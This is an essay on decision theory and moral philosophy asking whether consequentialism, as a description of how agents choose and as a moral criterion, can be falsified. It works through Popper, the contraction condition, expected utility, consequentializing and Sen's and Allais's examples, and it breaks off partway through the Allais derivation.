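# Testing consequentialism as a theory of action: whether it can be falsified, and what would count against it

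## What it means to say that agents choose by consequences

Consequentialism is a family of views on which what matters about an act is its consequences. In moral philosophy, it holds that an act is right if no available alternative would have turned out better. Utilitarianism, the version that Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill made famous, measures "better" by total wellbeing. The word also has a descriptive use, in which an agent is a consequentialist if it chooses acts for what they will lead to, whether or not anyone would call the results good.

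Economists have built a great deal on versions of the descriptive claim that agents choose by consequences. Critics complain that the claim could not be wrong, because for any act one can name some result that the agent was after. If they are right, the claim's apparent successes do not support it, since it would have fitted the opposite behaviour just as well.

### A criterion and a description

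In *Consequentialism*, Vallentyne (2006) gives the moral criterion in its maximizing form: an action is permissible if and only if its consequences are at least as good as those of every feasible alternative. He adds that this is a standard for judging acts, and that agents need not apply it when deciding what to do. Suppose a thief steals a yacht only to get rich by selling it. Unknown to him, its owners are terrorists who needed it for an attack, and taking it will save thousands of lives. The theft may well have the best consequences of anything he could have done, and if so, the criterion makes it permissible whatever his motive.

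The same thief is a very clear example of someone who chooses by consequences in the descriptive sense. He wants money and takes the yacht because it will get him money. The description would fit equally well if he had stolen the yacht to save the thousands, because it does not require his aims to be either good or selfish.

If psychologists established that people act entirely on habit and rules and never choose by consequences, the descriptive theory would be false. That would not refute the criterion, and would imply only that people who do the right thing do it by luck or good habits. Vallentyne thinks that someone who accepts the criterion should mostly follow rules of thumb such as "don't lie", because constant calculation wastes time and leads to mistakes. So even a lifetime of following rules is weak evidence that a person rejects the criterion. In decision theory, likewise, the Stanford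 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out that the standard theory of choice under risk makes faulty predictions in many real situations, and that this does not settle whether people should decide as the theory recommends.

Behavioural evidence can still bear on the criterion indirectly. If people have no moral duty to do what they are unable to do, then a psychological finding that they are unable to act for the best would count against the criterion. But the claim about duty belongs to moral philosophy, and a defender of the criterion could reject it.

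Some economists use descriptive theories only to predict choices and make no claim about what goes on in the chooser's head, while other theorists also mean to describe the mechanism. A strong example of the second kind comes from a 2021 discussion of artificial intelligence between the researchers Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky described consequentialism as a kind of search, in which a system looks for inputs that lead to results and settles on those whose results score highly. He said that humans contain "fragments" of this. A human can get food in one environment and again in a different one, so he argued that something inside must be finding the movements that lead to food. This argument depends on the human succeeding from varied starting points. A creature that made the same movements everywhere, and ate only where they happened to work, would not support it.

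### An umbrella and a raincoat

An example from the Stanford entry illustrates most of the vocabulary. A woman about to go on a long walk has to decide whether to bring her umbrella. Taking it and leaving it are her *acts*. An *outcome* is what an act brings about, and she cares about three: being dry with her hands free, being dry but carrying an umbrella, and being wet. Which one she gets depends partly on the weather, which she does not control. Her *preference ranking* orders the outcomes, with dry and free-handed at the top and wet at the bottom. Theorists usually require such a ranking to be complete, so that it covers any two outcomes, and transitive, so that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

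Suppose it is already pouring, so that each act has one sure outcome, and a raincoat hangs next to the umbrella. Her *menu*, the set of options open to her in this choice, is now umbrella, raincoat, or nothing. A *choice function* is a rule that specifies which option or options she picks from each menu she might face. She must pick at least one, and only from that menu. If she always picks whatever is highest in a fixed ranking, the ranking determines her choice function.

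It then has to satisfy the *contraction condition*, which economists also call property alpha. If she chooses an option from a large menu, she still chooses it from any smaller menu that contains it. In symbols, where $C(M)$ is what she chooses from menu $M$:

$$\text{if } B \subseteq A,\ x \in B \text{ and } x \in C(A), \text{ then } x \in C(B).$$

An option that is at least as good as everything on a menu is also at least as good as everything on any part of that menu. So if she picks the umbrella when she could also take the raincoat or nothing, she should still pick the umbrella when the raincoat is at the cleaner's. If she instead walks out with nothing, no single ranking of the three options could have produced both choices.

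Contraction alone does not guarantee that choices fit a preference relation. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (Brandt and Harrenstein, 2009) cites a result by the economist Amartya Sen that choices fit a preference relation exactly when they satisfy both contraction and an expansion condition. The expansion condition requires that an option chosen from each of two menus also be chosen when the menus are combined.

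This test is nearly a clean one, but someone can violate the contraction condition without being confused. Suppose the woman shares her house, and with the raincoat gone, the umbrella is the last thing in the hall that keeps off the rain, so she leaves it for her housemate. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concludes from such possibilities that one cannot determine whether a choice function is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. That seems right, but it also makes it hard to treat any violation as evidence of inconsistency, since with enough imagination one can find a reason like hers for almost any pair of choices.

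### When the weather is uncertain

Back to a morning when it may or may not rain. A ranking of outcomes no longer tells her what to do, because leaving the umbrella might give her the best outcome or the worst. The usual theory assigns each outcome a number, its *utility*, and weights it by how likely the outcome is if she performs the act. The *expected utility* of an act $A$ is

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o),$$

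where $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ given the act and $U(o)$ is its utility. Say the chance of rain is 0.6, and the utilities are 10 for dry and free-handed, 5 for dry with the umbrella and 0 for wet. Then:

$$EU(\text{take}) = 1 \times 5 = 5$$
$$EU(\text{leave}) = 0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 10 = 4$$

She takes the umbrella. If the three utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes rank in the same order, but taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it is worth 4.4, so she leaves it at home. Under risk, her choice depends on how far apart the utilities are as well as on their order.

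The zero point and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature, so we can set getting wet at 0, staying dry with free hands at 10, and staying dry but carrying the umbrella at $u$. At a 0.6 chance of rain, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 4, so she takes it if $u$ is above 4 and leaves it if $u$ is below 4. Either choice fits her ranking of the outcomes. An observer who knows only that ranking and watches her on one morning therefore learns something about $u$ but nothing about whether she maximizes expected utility.

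A second morning makes it possible to test the theory. Suppose she took the umbrella on the first morning, so $u$ is at least 4. If the chance of rain is now 0.8, leaving the umbrella at home is worth only 2, so the theory predicts that she will take it again. If she leaves it, either the theory or one of the assumptions behind the prediction is wrong.

### What a theory has to rule out

The idea that theories ought to do this comes mainly from the philosopher Karl Popper. Popper (1957), in *Science*, recalls growing uneasy in Vienna in 1919 with the psychologies of Sigmund Freud and Alfred Adler, whose admirers found confirmation wherever they looked. He once described to Adler the case of a child that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler analysed it easily, although he had never seen the child.

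Popper imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. Adler could say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime while the second needed to prove he dared to attempt the rescue. Freud's theory can explain both men just as easily. Popper could think of no human behaviour that either theory couldn't explain, and he came to see this as their weakness. He contrasted them with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which predicted that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If astronomers had found no shift, the theory would have been refuted.

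A theory is *falsifiable* if it is incompatible with some possible observation. Popper held that a good theory forbids certain things to happen, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. In his example, one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another sacrifices his life trying to save the child. The descriptive theory easily accounts for both men, since the first wanted the child dead, the second wanted the child alive, and so both chose by consequences. Stated this way, the theory forbids nothing. The version about the woman and her two mornings does forbid something, which makes it more interesting even if it turns out to be false.

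An unfalsifiable claim need not be false or silly. Popper did not doubt that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly. Likewise, it may be true that everyone who acts on purpose has some purpose. But those purposes are not evidence for a theory that already assumes them.

Even the two-morning prediction does not follow from expected utility theory alone. We must also assume that the woman saw the forecast and believed it, dislikes getting wet as much as she did last week, and owns a working umbrella. These are *auxiliary assumptions*, claims outside the theory that are needed to derive the prediction. If the prediction fails, the theory and the auxiliary assumptions cannot all be true, but logic alone does not determine which of them to give up.

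The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that, in his view, one genuine counter-instance logically refutes a universal law, but a single conflicting observation is never enough in practice to falsify a theory. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* says that after a failed prediction, scientists may revise the theory, drop it for a rival, or keep it and change an auxiliary assumption. Whichever they do, they must aim at new predictions that could also fail.

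When a prediction fails, it is often hard to tell whether the theory or an assumption about the agent's beliefs or desires is wrong, but some cases are easy. If the defender of expected utility says that the woman never saw the forecast, we can check by asking her or by looking at what she does on days when she has seen it. But if the defender says that she must have felt like getting wet, and the only evidence is that she got wet, then no behavior could count against the theory, and it no longer predicts anything.

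### The kept promise

Suppose Ines has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. On Friday somebody offers her 500 euros to work that day instead. She turns it down and helps her friend. A critic of the descriptive theory says that Ines did not choose by consequences, because she helped only because she had promised to. The defender answers that keeping her promise was the outcome she wanted.

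The defender's use of "outcome" is standard in moral philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, philosophers now usually count everything that would be the case if the agent performed an act as part of its outcome, including the fact that she kept a promise. The entry also describes a view on which every intentional act aims at making the world go a certain way, though the aim may be only to do the act itself, as when someone runs merely in order to run.

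The worry is that the defender could have explained whatever Ines did in the same way. If she had taken the 500 euros, the defender would have said that she wanted the money more. Whatever she does, the defender ranks the world in which she does it highest among her preferences. Moral philosophers use a similar method, the Footian Procedure, which takes a rival moral theory and ranks the outcome of every act it permits above the outcome of every available act it prohibits. If the rival's judgements have the right structure, the result is a consequentialist theory with the same verdicts. Some philosophers dismiss this result as a gimmick, while others find it useful because it translates the rival theory into consequentialist terms. The translation is harmless as long as nobody treats it as evidence of what Ines wanted.

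What the theory claims depends on what "wanted" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a long dispute between behaviourists, who hold that a preference is only a pattern in what someone chooses, and mentalists, who hold that it is a state of mind that can cause the choice. On the behaviourist view, saying that Ines preferred keeping her promise to having the money only restates that she kept it when she could have had the money. The statement says more than that only when her other choices have to fit the same pattern. On the mentalist view, it could be false even of this one Saturday, because she might have carried the boxes without being in that state of mind.

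Suppose Ines has promised to do something on Saturday, and on Friday she turns down money to break the promise. A defender of consequentialism has to say what she wanted in enough detail to predict her other choices. If she wants promises kept, no matter whose, then other things being equal we should expect her to break hers if that would stop two other people from breaking theirs. If she wants her *own* promises kept, we should expect her to refuse that trade, but to break this promise if that were the only way to keep two equally weighty promises of hers next month. If she refuses that too, the defender can still say she wanted to keep this promise on this Saturday, but that predicts almost nothing about what she will do on any other day. It would help if the defender had also said, before Friday's offer, roughly how much a kept promise is worth to her, because there would then be a sum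 for which we should expect her to break it.

Even a detailed answer with a good record might reverse the order of explanation. The moral philosophers E. F. Carritt and W. D. Ross argued that if broken promises are bad, they are bad because it is wrong to break promises. A parallel suggestion about Ines's psychology is that she wants the promise kept only because she already takes herself to owe it, and the want adds nothing to what moves her. The defender thinks the want got her out of bed. What she did on Saturday doesn't show which view is right, since she would have carried the boxes in either case.

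## Stating the claim so that it could be false

A defender of the descriptive theory could say, at the very least, that Ines was maximizing something in the case of her friend's boxes. Extended to everyone, this becomes the *bare maximization claim* that every agent maximizes something or other. It doesn't specify what, so nobody can object that Ines wanted something else. In 1981 the economist Lawrence Boland argued that criticizing this claim with evidence was futile because no evidence could establish or refute it.

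### Everyone maximizes something

Dasgupta, Kumar and Pattanaik (1999), in *Consistent Choice and Falsifiability of the Maximization Hypothesis*, reconstruct Boland's argument, which begins with a point of Popper's about logic. If there is no end to the swans, we can never verify that all swans are white, because the next one might be black. For the same reason, we can never refute the statement that there is a black swan somewhere. The bare maximization claim contains both kinds of statement. We can't verify it, because it covers every agent and there is no end to the agents. Nor can we refute it, because it requires only that each agent maximize something, and there is no end to the candidates. If Ines was not after money or comfort, she may have been after something nobody has thought of yet.

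This does not show that the claim is true. In *The principles of economics*, Boland (1992) complains that many readers thought he was defending it, when he had only criticized the existing arguments against it. O'Gorman (1987), for example, calls his argument a "methodological defence" of maximization. Boland himself thinks the assumption might be false, and that economists use it in a way that shields it from criticism.

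Dasgupta and colleagues think the argument fails even as logic. Their counterexample is the claim that everyone who grew up outside a clinic breathed, in their first year, some air pollutant that makes anyone exposed that early completely bald by twenty-five. This claim is also about every person, and it also requires only that there be some such pollutant, from an endless class of them. But a single thirty-year-old who has hair and grew up outside a clinic would refute it.

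The baldness claim is refutable because every candidate pollutant leads to the same prediction, so it doesn't matter how many candidates there are. The candidates for what Ines maximizes lead to different predictions, and when one fails, another may fit. Write $B(\alpha)$ for all the behaviour that would count as maximizing $\alpha$. Then the claim that she maximizes something allows

$$\bigcup_{\alpha} B(\alpha),$$

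which is everything that fits at least one candidate. The claim is falsifiable if some possible behaviour lies outside this set. So Boland's conclusion is right if the theory admits every candidate that anyone could think up, but it does not follow from the words "there is something" alone.

Bruce Caldwell, another economist, agreed in 1983 that the claim is untestable but gave different reasons. He argued that it does not specify what agents maximize and that inconsistent choices do not refute it. If a woman takes her umbrella today and leaves it at home tomorrow in the same rain, her tastes may have changed or she may have learned something, so she may have maximized on both days.

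Dasgupta and colleagues reject both reasons. A theorist can leave the goal unnamed and still require that one ranking account for all of an agent's choices, and some sets of choices fit no ranking. The theorist can also word the requirement so that a change of taste violates it. This answers Caldwell, but the stricter claim is false of anyone whose tastes change, such as someone who gets tired of carrying an umbrella.

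Dasgupta and colleagues reject the usual arguments but agree with their conclusion. They hold that an outside observer can never have valid grounds for deciding, from someone's choices alone, that she has satisfied or violated the consistency conditions. This is close to Sen's point about needing something outside the choices. If this is right, anyone who wants to test the theory has to supply that missing part before looking at the choices. Boland uses this requirement to distinguish explaining behaviour from explaining it away. Someone who is certain that people maximize can treat any apparent irrationality as a sign that their true utility function is more complicated than it looked. To explain the behaviour, she has to state the form of the function in advance, so that it could turn out to be wrong.

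### A utility function for anything at all

There is a recipe for explaining away everything at once. Watch what the agent does in each situation $s$ and write it down as $f(s)$. Then give utility 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else:

$$u(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = f(s) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the utility function $u$ assigns 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to each alternative, the agent always maximizes $u$. This works for Ines, for a man who settles everything by tossing a coin, once we have seen how the coin landed, and even for a stone rolling downhill, if we count the other directions as its alternatives. Adding probabilities does not prevent this, because a certain 1 also has a higher expected utility than a certain 0.

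The function $u$ fits every observed act because we assign each act's utility only after seeing the act. It therefore gives no prediction for next Saturday. It contains the same information as the list of acts, relabelled as utility.

The recipe succeeds only because $u$ may depend on the situation. Taking the umbrella when there is also a raincoat in the hall counts as different from taking it when there isn't, and each gets its own number. Alva and Doğan (2021), in *Choice and Market Design*, make the relevant assumption explicit. In their general model, an agent's choice can depend on the whole state of the environment. They simplify this to a choice from a menu only when the environment affects the choice solely through the menu. That restriction could be false of a given agent, and a test needs some restriction of this sort.

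If utility may depend on the option but not on the situation, and the woman picks exactly one thing from each menu, her choices must satisfy the contraction condition. With three options, she has a real choice on four menus, the full set and each of the three pairs, so there are $3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 = 24$ possible patterns of choice. There are six ways to rank three things without ties, and each produces a different pattern. A fixed ranking is therefore compatible with 6 patterns and rules out the other 18, while the recipe rules out none.

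*The Axiomatic Structure of Empirical Content* (Christopher Chambers, Federico Echenique and Eran Shmaya, 2014) gives a general account of which part of a theory observations can test. Roughly, it shows that we can state this part entirely in sentences that each rule out some finite combination of observations. The rest of the theory makes no difference to which data it allows.

Take the theory that a person's preferences are transitive and complete, and suppose that we can sometimes observe her preferring one thing to another. Transitivity is testable because it rules out some combinations of observations, such as her preferring the umbrella to the raincoat, the raincoat to nothing, and nothing to the umbrella. No list of observed preferences contradicts completeness, because she may be able to make comparisons that we haven't seen her make. The bare maximization claim, with every candidate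 admitted, is like completeness in that it rules out no combination of observations.

### A ranking of outcomes, not of acts

A fixed ranking must also rank the right things. Dasgupta and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which one player picks a row and the other picks a column at the same time. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
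| **B** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| **C** | 0, 0 | 1, 10 | 0, 0 |

The row player never does better with C than with B, and sometimes does worse, so the column player can expect A or B. Against those two, X is never worse for the column player than Y or Z, and it is better against B. The row player therefore expects X and plays A, for a payoff of 2. If B is removed, the column player never does worse against A and C with Y than with X or Z, and Y gives the column player 10 if the row player plays C. The row player therefore expects Y and plays C, for a payoff of 1.

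The row player picks A from {A, B, C} and C from {A, C}. These choices break the contraction condition, and no ranking of A, B and C could produce them. Yet the player wants a high payoff in both games and reasons carefully about how to get it. Removing B changed what the other player would do, and so changed what A would lead to. This should not count as a failure under a theory on which people choose by consequences, so the theory has to rank outcomes rather than acts. We can use choices between acts as evidence about that ranking only when we know what the agent expects each act to lead to.

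### Four claims that forbid something

The bare claim has several stronger versions, and people who call agents consequentialists do not all mean the same one. The table lists the four that matter most, with the woman and her umbrella as the example.

| Claim | What it forbids | An observation that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| **Stable-ranking claim.** Her choices maximize one fixed ranking of outcomes that we specified in advance. | Choices that no single ranking could produce. | In a certain downpour, she takes the umbrella when there is also a raincoat, and goes out with nothing when there isn't. |
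| **Expected-utility claim.** Under risk, she maximizes the probability-weighted average of one fixed utility function. | Choices that no single set of utilities could produce, given the probabilities and her ranking of the sure outcomes. | She would rather stay dry with free hands than get wet, yet she takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is 60% and leaves it when the chance is 80%. |
| **Tree-independence claim.** Her choice depends only on the outcomes she can still reach and their probabilities. | Letting the past, or the layout of the decision, make a difference when these are the same. | She goes on a guided walk in the rain if she paid 10 euros for the ticket, but not if the ticket was a gift and she lost 10 euros in the street. |
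| **Outcome-guidance claim.** Her representation of what the act will lead to, and of how much that is worth, causes the act. | Doing the same thing whatever she expects from it and however little she values that. | She keeps taking the umbrella to stay dry after learning that it leaks and will keep nothing dry. |

Every entry in the last column assumes that we have described the outcomes correctly and settled on the description beforehand. If having wasted 10 euros on a ticket is itself an outcome she dislikes, the guided walk is no longer a counterexample.

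Outcome-guidance is a claim about what causes an action, while the other three are about patterns of choice, so the four are not stronger and weaker versions of a single claim. Some of them are still logically connected. The expected-utility claim includes a stable ranking of sure outcomes, and the economist Peter Hammond proved that tree-independence, with some further assumptions, leads to expected utility. But a man whose tastes change every hour may still choose each act for what it will bring about, even though his choices violate the stable-ranking claim. A very simple organism may behave as if it had a fixed ranking without representing any outcome.

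*Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, a forum post, shows how much depends on the choice of definition. In its set-up, an agent faces a numbered list of actions, each with a *lottery* that assigns a probability to each possible outcome. The agent counts as consequentialist if the list of lotteries completely determines which action it takes, or the probability that it takes each one. By this definition, an agent is consequentialist if it always picks the first action, if it picks at random with equal odds, or if it gives each outcome a number and picks the action whose expected number is closest to 12.

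The agent that always picks the first action would do so even if it led to disaster, so it badly fails the outcome-guidance claim. It also breaks the stable-ranking claim, since listing the same options in a different order can change which outcome it ends up with. The forum definition still counts this agent as a consequentialist, because it is a version of the tree-independence claim that lets the order of the list matter. But it excludes any agent whose choice depends on something that is not in the list. Suppose that the lotteries leave out whether anyone has kept a promise. If Ines helps her friend when she has promised to, and takes the money when she hasn't, she is not a consequentialist in this sense.

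The post adds a second condition to get from this very permissive definition to expected utility. Suppose an agent must appoint a successor to face a later choice, and one candidate would bring about the same lotteries as the agent itself. A *reflectively stable* agent appoints that candidate or makes another appointment that leads to the same overall result. The post's theorem is that the consequentialists who meet this condition are exactly the expected utility maximizers. An agent that always picks the first action fails the condition, because it appoints the first candidate on the list even if that candidate always picks the second action and the second candidate is exactly like the agent. Most of the theorem's restrictions on behaviour therefore come from reflective stability, and calling an agent "consequentialist" in the post's sense rules out much less than the word suggests.

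### Turning a ban on lying into a ranking

A similar problem arises for theories about what people ought to do. Moral philosophers can *consequentialize* a rival theory by turning its verdicts into a ranking of outcomes, as the Footian Procedure does. If this is always possible, consequentialism as a moral criterion may be as empty as the bare maximization claim.

A theory that bans lying absolutely forbids Marta to lie even when she knows that her one lie would prevent her colleagues Karl and Petra from telling one each. A ranking on which lies are bad no matter who tells them implies that she should lie, since one lie is better than two.

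| | Marta's lies | Karl's lies | Petra's lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marta lies** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Marta refuses** | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The consequentializer therefore makes the ranking *agent-relative*, which means that different people rank the same outcomes differently. Each person is to compare outcomes first by how many lies she herself tells, and to consider other people's lies only to break ties. Marta ranks refusing higher, because she then tells no lies instead of one. Karl ranks the outcome in which Marta lies higher, because he tells no lies in it. The two rankings conflict, but each person does better on their own ranking by not lying, as the ban requires.

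Marta's ranking also has to be relative to times, so that avoiding a lie now takes priority over avoiding any later lies. Otherwise, if a lie today would save her from telling two next week, her ranking would favour the lie, which an absolute ban forbids. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, S. Andrew Schroeder describes the resulting theory as roughly one on which each agent assigns infinite disvalue to her own lies. He adds that an opponent of consequentialism may reasonably find this hard to believe as an account of value. It makes Marta's lie this afternoon incomparably worse than the same lie told by Karl, or by Marta herself next week.

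Defenders have tried to support the ranking of outcomes independently of the verdicts about which acts are right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some of them argue that people have a special responsibility for their own acts, and so ought to prefer outcomes in which they are not the wrongdoers. They also let judgements about preference count against the theory they started from. Suppose the original theory requires a mother to hand her daughter over to the police, but we judge that she ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't. A consequentializer who takes both judgements seriously has to give one of them up. This is better than reading the ranking off the verdicts, because the ranking can now conflict with them.

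### Which theories resist

Douglas Portmore and James Dreier have claimed that the translation works very widely. Hurley, in *The Consequentializing Argument Against…Consequentializing?*, quotes Portmore's 2007 claim that any remotely plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts. Dreier's version, which he calls the Extensional Equivalence Thesis, is that for each plausible moral view, some consequentialist view agrees with it about the status of every act.

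Both versions contain the word "plausible", so if a theory turns out to have no counterpart, the defender can explain away the counterexample by deciding that the theory was not plausible to begin with.

In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) looks for theories that have no consequentialist counterpart. He concedes as much as he can to the other side by letting "the good" mean whatever ought to be maximized. Consequentialism then seems to say only that what ought to be maximized ought to be maximized. Brown compares this with an old chemical theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. If "phlogiston" just means the substance that burning releases, the theory sounds true by definition, but it was false because burning releases no such substance. In the same way, there may be nothing that ought to be maximized.

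Brown then defines a moral theory as consequentialist if there is exactly one complete and transitive ranking of possible worlds such that, in every choice, the right options are those ranked highest. He proves that a theory fits this definition if and only if it meets three conditions.

*Agent neutrality* requires that the same options be right no matter who is choosing. The ban on lying violates this requirement because, if each could choose between the two outcomes in the table, Marta would have to pick the one in which Karl and Petra lie, and Karl would have to pick the one in which Marta lies.

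*No moral dilemmas* requires that every choice include at least one right option. Consider a theory under which violating someone's rights is always wrong, and people have so many rights that violating one is sometimes unavoidable. Every option is then wrong, but a complete ranking of finitely many options always has at least one top-ranked option, which consequentialism counts as right.

*Dominance* requires that if $x$ is right and $y$ is wrong in one choice, then $y$ is never right in any choice where $x$ is available. Brown's example of a theory that violates it is a form of utilitarianism on which an option is right if it yields at least 0.8 times as much wellbeing as every alternative. When the options yield 100, 80 and 120, the threshold is 96, so the first is right and the second is wrong. When the third option yields 60 instead, the threshold drops to 80 and both of the first two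 are right. Dominance is a version of the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, which economists apply to what people choose instead of what they ought to choose. So much of the content of both the moral criterion and the stable-ranking claim comes from this condition.

The first of the three failures is the least damaging to the consequentializer. Brown considers giving each agent her own ranking, but rejects this because there would then be many equally good ways to compare an outcome from Marta's position with one from Karl's, so no single ranking would be *the* good. But nobody needs to make that comparison to decide what to do. A defender could drop the demand for a single ranking and keep one per person, and the theory would still exclude moral dilemmas and violations of dominance.

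Brown also considers avoiding dominance by making the ranking relative to the menu, which would be much worse. The option worth 80 could then rank below the option worth 100 on one menu and level with it on another. Once each menu can have its own ranking, the recipe with the ones and zeros can produce a ranking to match any set of moral verdicts, as long as something is always permitted.

The defenders' other replies also change the definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Dreier dismisses theories with moral dilemmas as implausible, while others propose a circular ranking, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Each option then has a better alternative, so all three are wrong, but this produces the dilemma only by giving up transitivity.

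Sometimes the two sides disagree about whether a theory needs translating. *Self-other utilitarianism* uses two rankings, one by everyone's total wellbeing and one by the total for everyone except the agent. The encyclopedia presents it as a consequentialist theory that permits an act unless a single alternative beats it on both rankings. Brown's stricter version permits only acts that come top on at least one ranking. He argues that this version cannot be consequentialized because it violates dominance. The two versions give the same verdicts in his example, so the encyclopedia's version violates dominance too. Whether it is consequentialist therefore depends on what counts as maximizing.

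### Equal verdicts, unequal reasons

Suppose the translation succeeds and the two theories agree about every act. Dreier thinks they are then notational variants with nothing left to disagree about, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are two names for one temperature. Portmore, however, points out that a utilitarian, a Kantian and a contractualist could permit exactly the same acts and still explain differently why those acts are permissible. Schroeder observes that the two positions are incompatible, because Portmore recommends the consequentialist counterpart as more attractive than the original, which it could not be if they were the same theory.

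Dreier's case rests on the idea that a good outcome is just one that we ought to choose. Schroeder replies with Robert Nozick's imagined theory that people should maximize the total happiness of all living beings but must never sacrifice a human being for the benefit of others. Happiness comes in amounts, and more for one creature can make up for less for another, whereas the constraint only sorts acts into permitted and forbidden. It seems reasonable to call the first part of this theory a view about goodness and the second part something else, even if a single ranking could reproduce the combined verdicts. Converting the theory into such a ranking would lose the distinction between the two parts, while converting between temperature scales loses no such distinction.

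Counting an act as part of its own outcome can also undermine the reason for wanting a consequentialist theory. In *The Rejection of Consequentializing*, Muñoz (2020) uses the case of a runaway trolley that will kill five workers unless you push a large man off a footbridge into its path. If we look only at what happens afterwards, pushing him is better, since one person dies instead of five. To conclude that pushing is wrong, the consequentializer has to say that the killing itself is bad. But Muñoz argues that consequentialism was attractive because of the idea that acting is just a way of producing outcomes, so there is nothing else to judge an act by. Someone who treats killing as worse than letting die, whatever the effects, can no longer rely on that idea. She has left room for reasons based on what is already the case, such as the man's right to his life or a promise she has made.

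Hurley argues that consequentialist counterparts of other moral theories often fail to match even those theories' verdicts. His example is Derek Parfit's gangster, who pays for his coffee only because paying suits him at the moment. Judged only by what he does, the gangster acts rightly. As Hurley reads them, Aristotle and Kant also evaluate whether he acted for the right reasons, and he did not. A consequentialist counterpart that ignores reasons does not reproduce this verdict, while one that ranks "paying for the right reasons" highest depends on Aristotle or Kant to specify those reasons, and then it only repeats their theory. A critic could reply that judging the gangster's reasons means judging him, not his act. Hurley answers by comparing action to belief. A lucky guess and knowledge may have the same content, but we still evaluate the believing differently.

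The gangster is easy to detect because his reasons would lead him to behave differently in other situations. Hurley notes that he might steal the money for the coffee, walk out without paying if he learned the security camera was broken, or keep the change if the barista gave him too much.

The ban on lying is a harder case. Suppose two people would never lie in any situation. One thinks she owes people the truth. The other compares the outcomes and always ranks the one in which she lies last. Their choice functions are identical, so we could not tell which of them chooses by consequences even from a complete record of what each would pick from every menu. The stable-ranking claim is true of both, provided that we specified the agent-relative ranking beforehand. The outcome-guidance claim is true only of the second, and we would need evidence about what produces her refusals to find that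 out.

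## Fixing what counts as an outcome before looking at the choices

To test whether an agent has a stable ranking of outcomes, we must first decide what the outcomes are. The woman who left the last umbrella for her housemate broke the contraction condition if the outcomes are just "umbrella", "raincoat" and "nothing", but not if they include what is left for her housemate. Changing the outcomes so that an apparent violation disappears is called *redescription*. Some redescription should be allowed, because she may care about her housemate, but unlimited redescription would make the stable-ranking claim as empty as the bare maximization claim.

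### The polite guest

The standard example comes from Sen's 1993 paper. A guest picks a slice of cake before somebody else does. When the plate holds a small, a medium and a large slice, she takes the medium one. When it holds only the small and the medium, she takes the small one:

$$C(\{S, M, L\}) = \{M\}, \qquad C(\{S, M\}) = \{S\}.$$

This breaks the contraction condition. She chose the medium slice when the plate held three slices, but not when it held only the medium slice and one other. No ranking of the three slices could produce both choices. Yet she seems sensible, since she is too polite to take the largest slice.

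Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, set out the usual repair, which is to include in each outcome what she leaves for the other person. With two slices on the plate, her options are "small for me, medium for the other" and "medium for me, small for the other". With three, they include "medium for me, small or large for the other". No outcome appears on both menus, so neither menu is part of the other. The contraction condition applies only when one menu is part of another, so she satisfies it vacuously.

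She would have satisfied it just as well by taking the medium slice from both plates, or the large one and then the small one. If she is now offered a plate with only the medium and the large slice, the original description and her choice from three slices imply that she will take the medium one. Under the new description, this plate also has its own outcomes, so we can't predict what she will choose from it.

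A less detailed redescription works better, one that describes each slice only by its rank on the plate as the largest, second-largest or third-largest. The menu of two is then {largest, second-largest}, which is part of the menu of three. She takes the second-largest slice from both, so this time she satisfies the contraction condition non-vacuously. We can also predict that she will take the medium slice when the plate holds only the medium and the large. Baccelli and Mongin mention the description by rank and treat it as equally vacuous, but that looks like a mistake, since the smaller menu is part of the larger one.

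In another of Sen's examples, a woman accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea when her only alternative is to stay away, but stays away when the acquaintance offers her a choice of tea or cocaine, because the added option gives her information about the house. The economist Walter Bossert handles this by treating "going for tea" as a set of possible outcomes, tea where people take cocaine and tea where they don't. The offer of cocaine rules out the second. Again, the two menus no longer overlap in the way that the contraction condition requires. But this redescription can be tested, because it implies that she should turn down an invitation to tea alone if a neighbour tells her about the cocaine beforehand.

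### Zero francs with regret

Redescription causes more trouble when the agent faces risk. In 1953 the French economist Allais proposed a pair of choices that has been a problem for expected utility theory ever since. One ball is drawn from an urn of 100 numbered balls, and the prizes are in millions of francs.

| Number on the ball | $p_1$ | $q_1$ | $p_2$ | $q_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 100 | 500 | 100 | 500 |
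| 11 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 12 to 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The agent chooses between $p_1$ and $q_1$, and then between $p_2$ and $q_2$. Allais thought a reasonable person could pick $p_1$ and $q_2$. $p_1$ guarantees her a fortune, and it would be rash to risk that. In the second pair she will probably get nothing whichever she picks, so she may as well try for the bigger prize.

No utility function allows both choices. If she picks $p_1$ over $q_1$, then

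$$u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.89\,u(100) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

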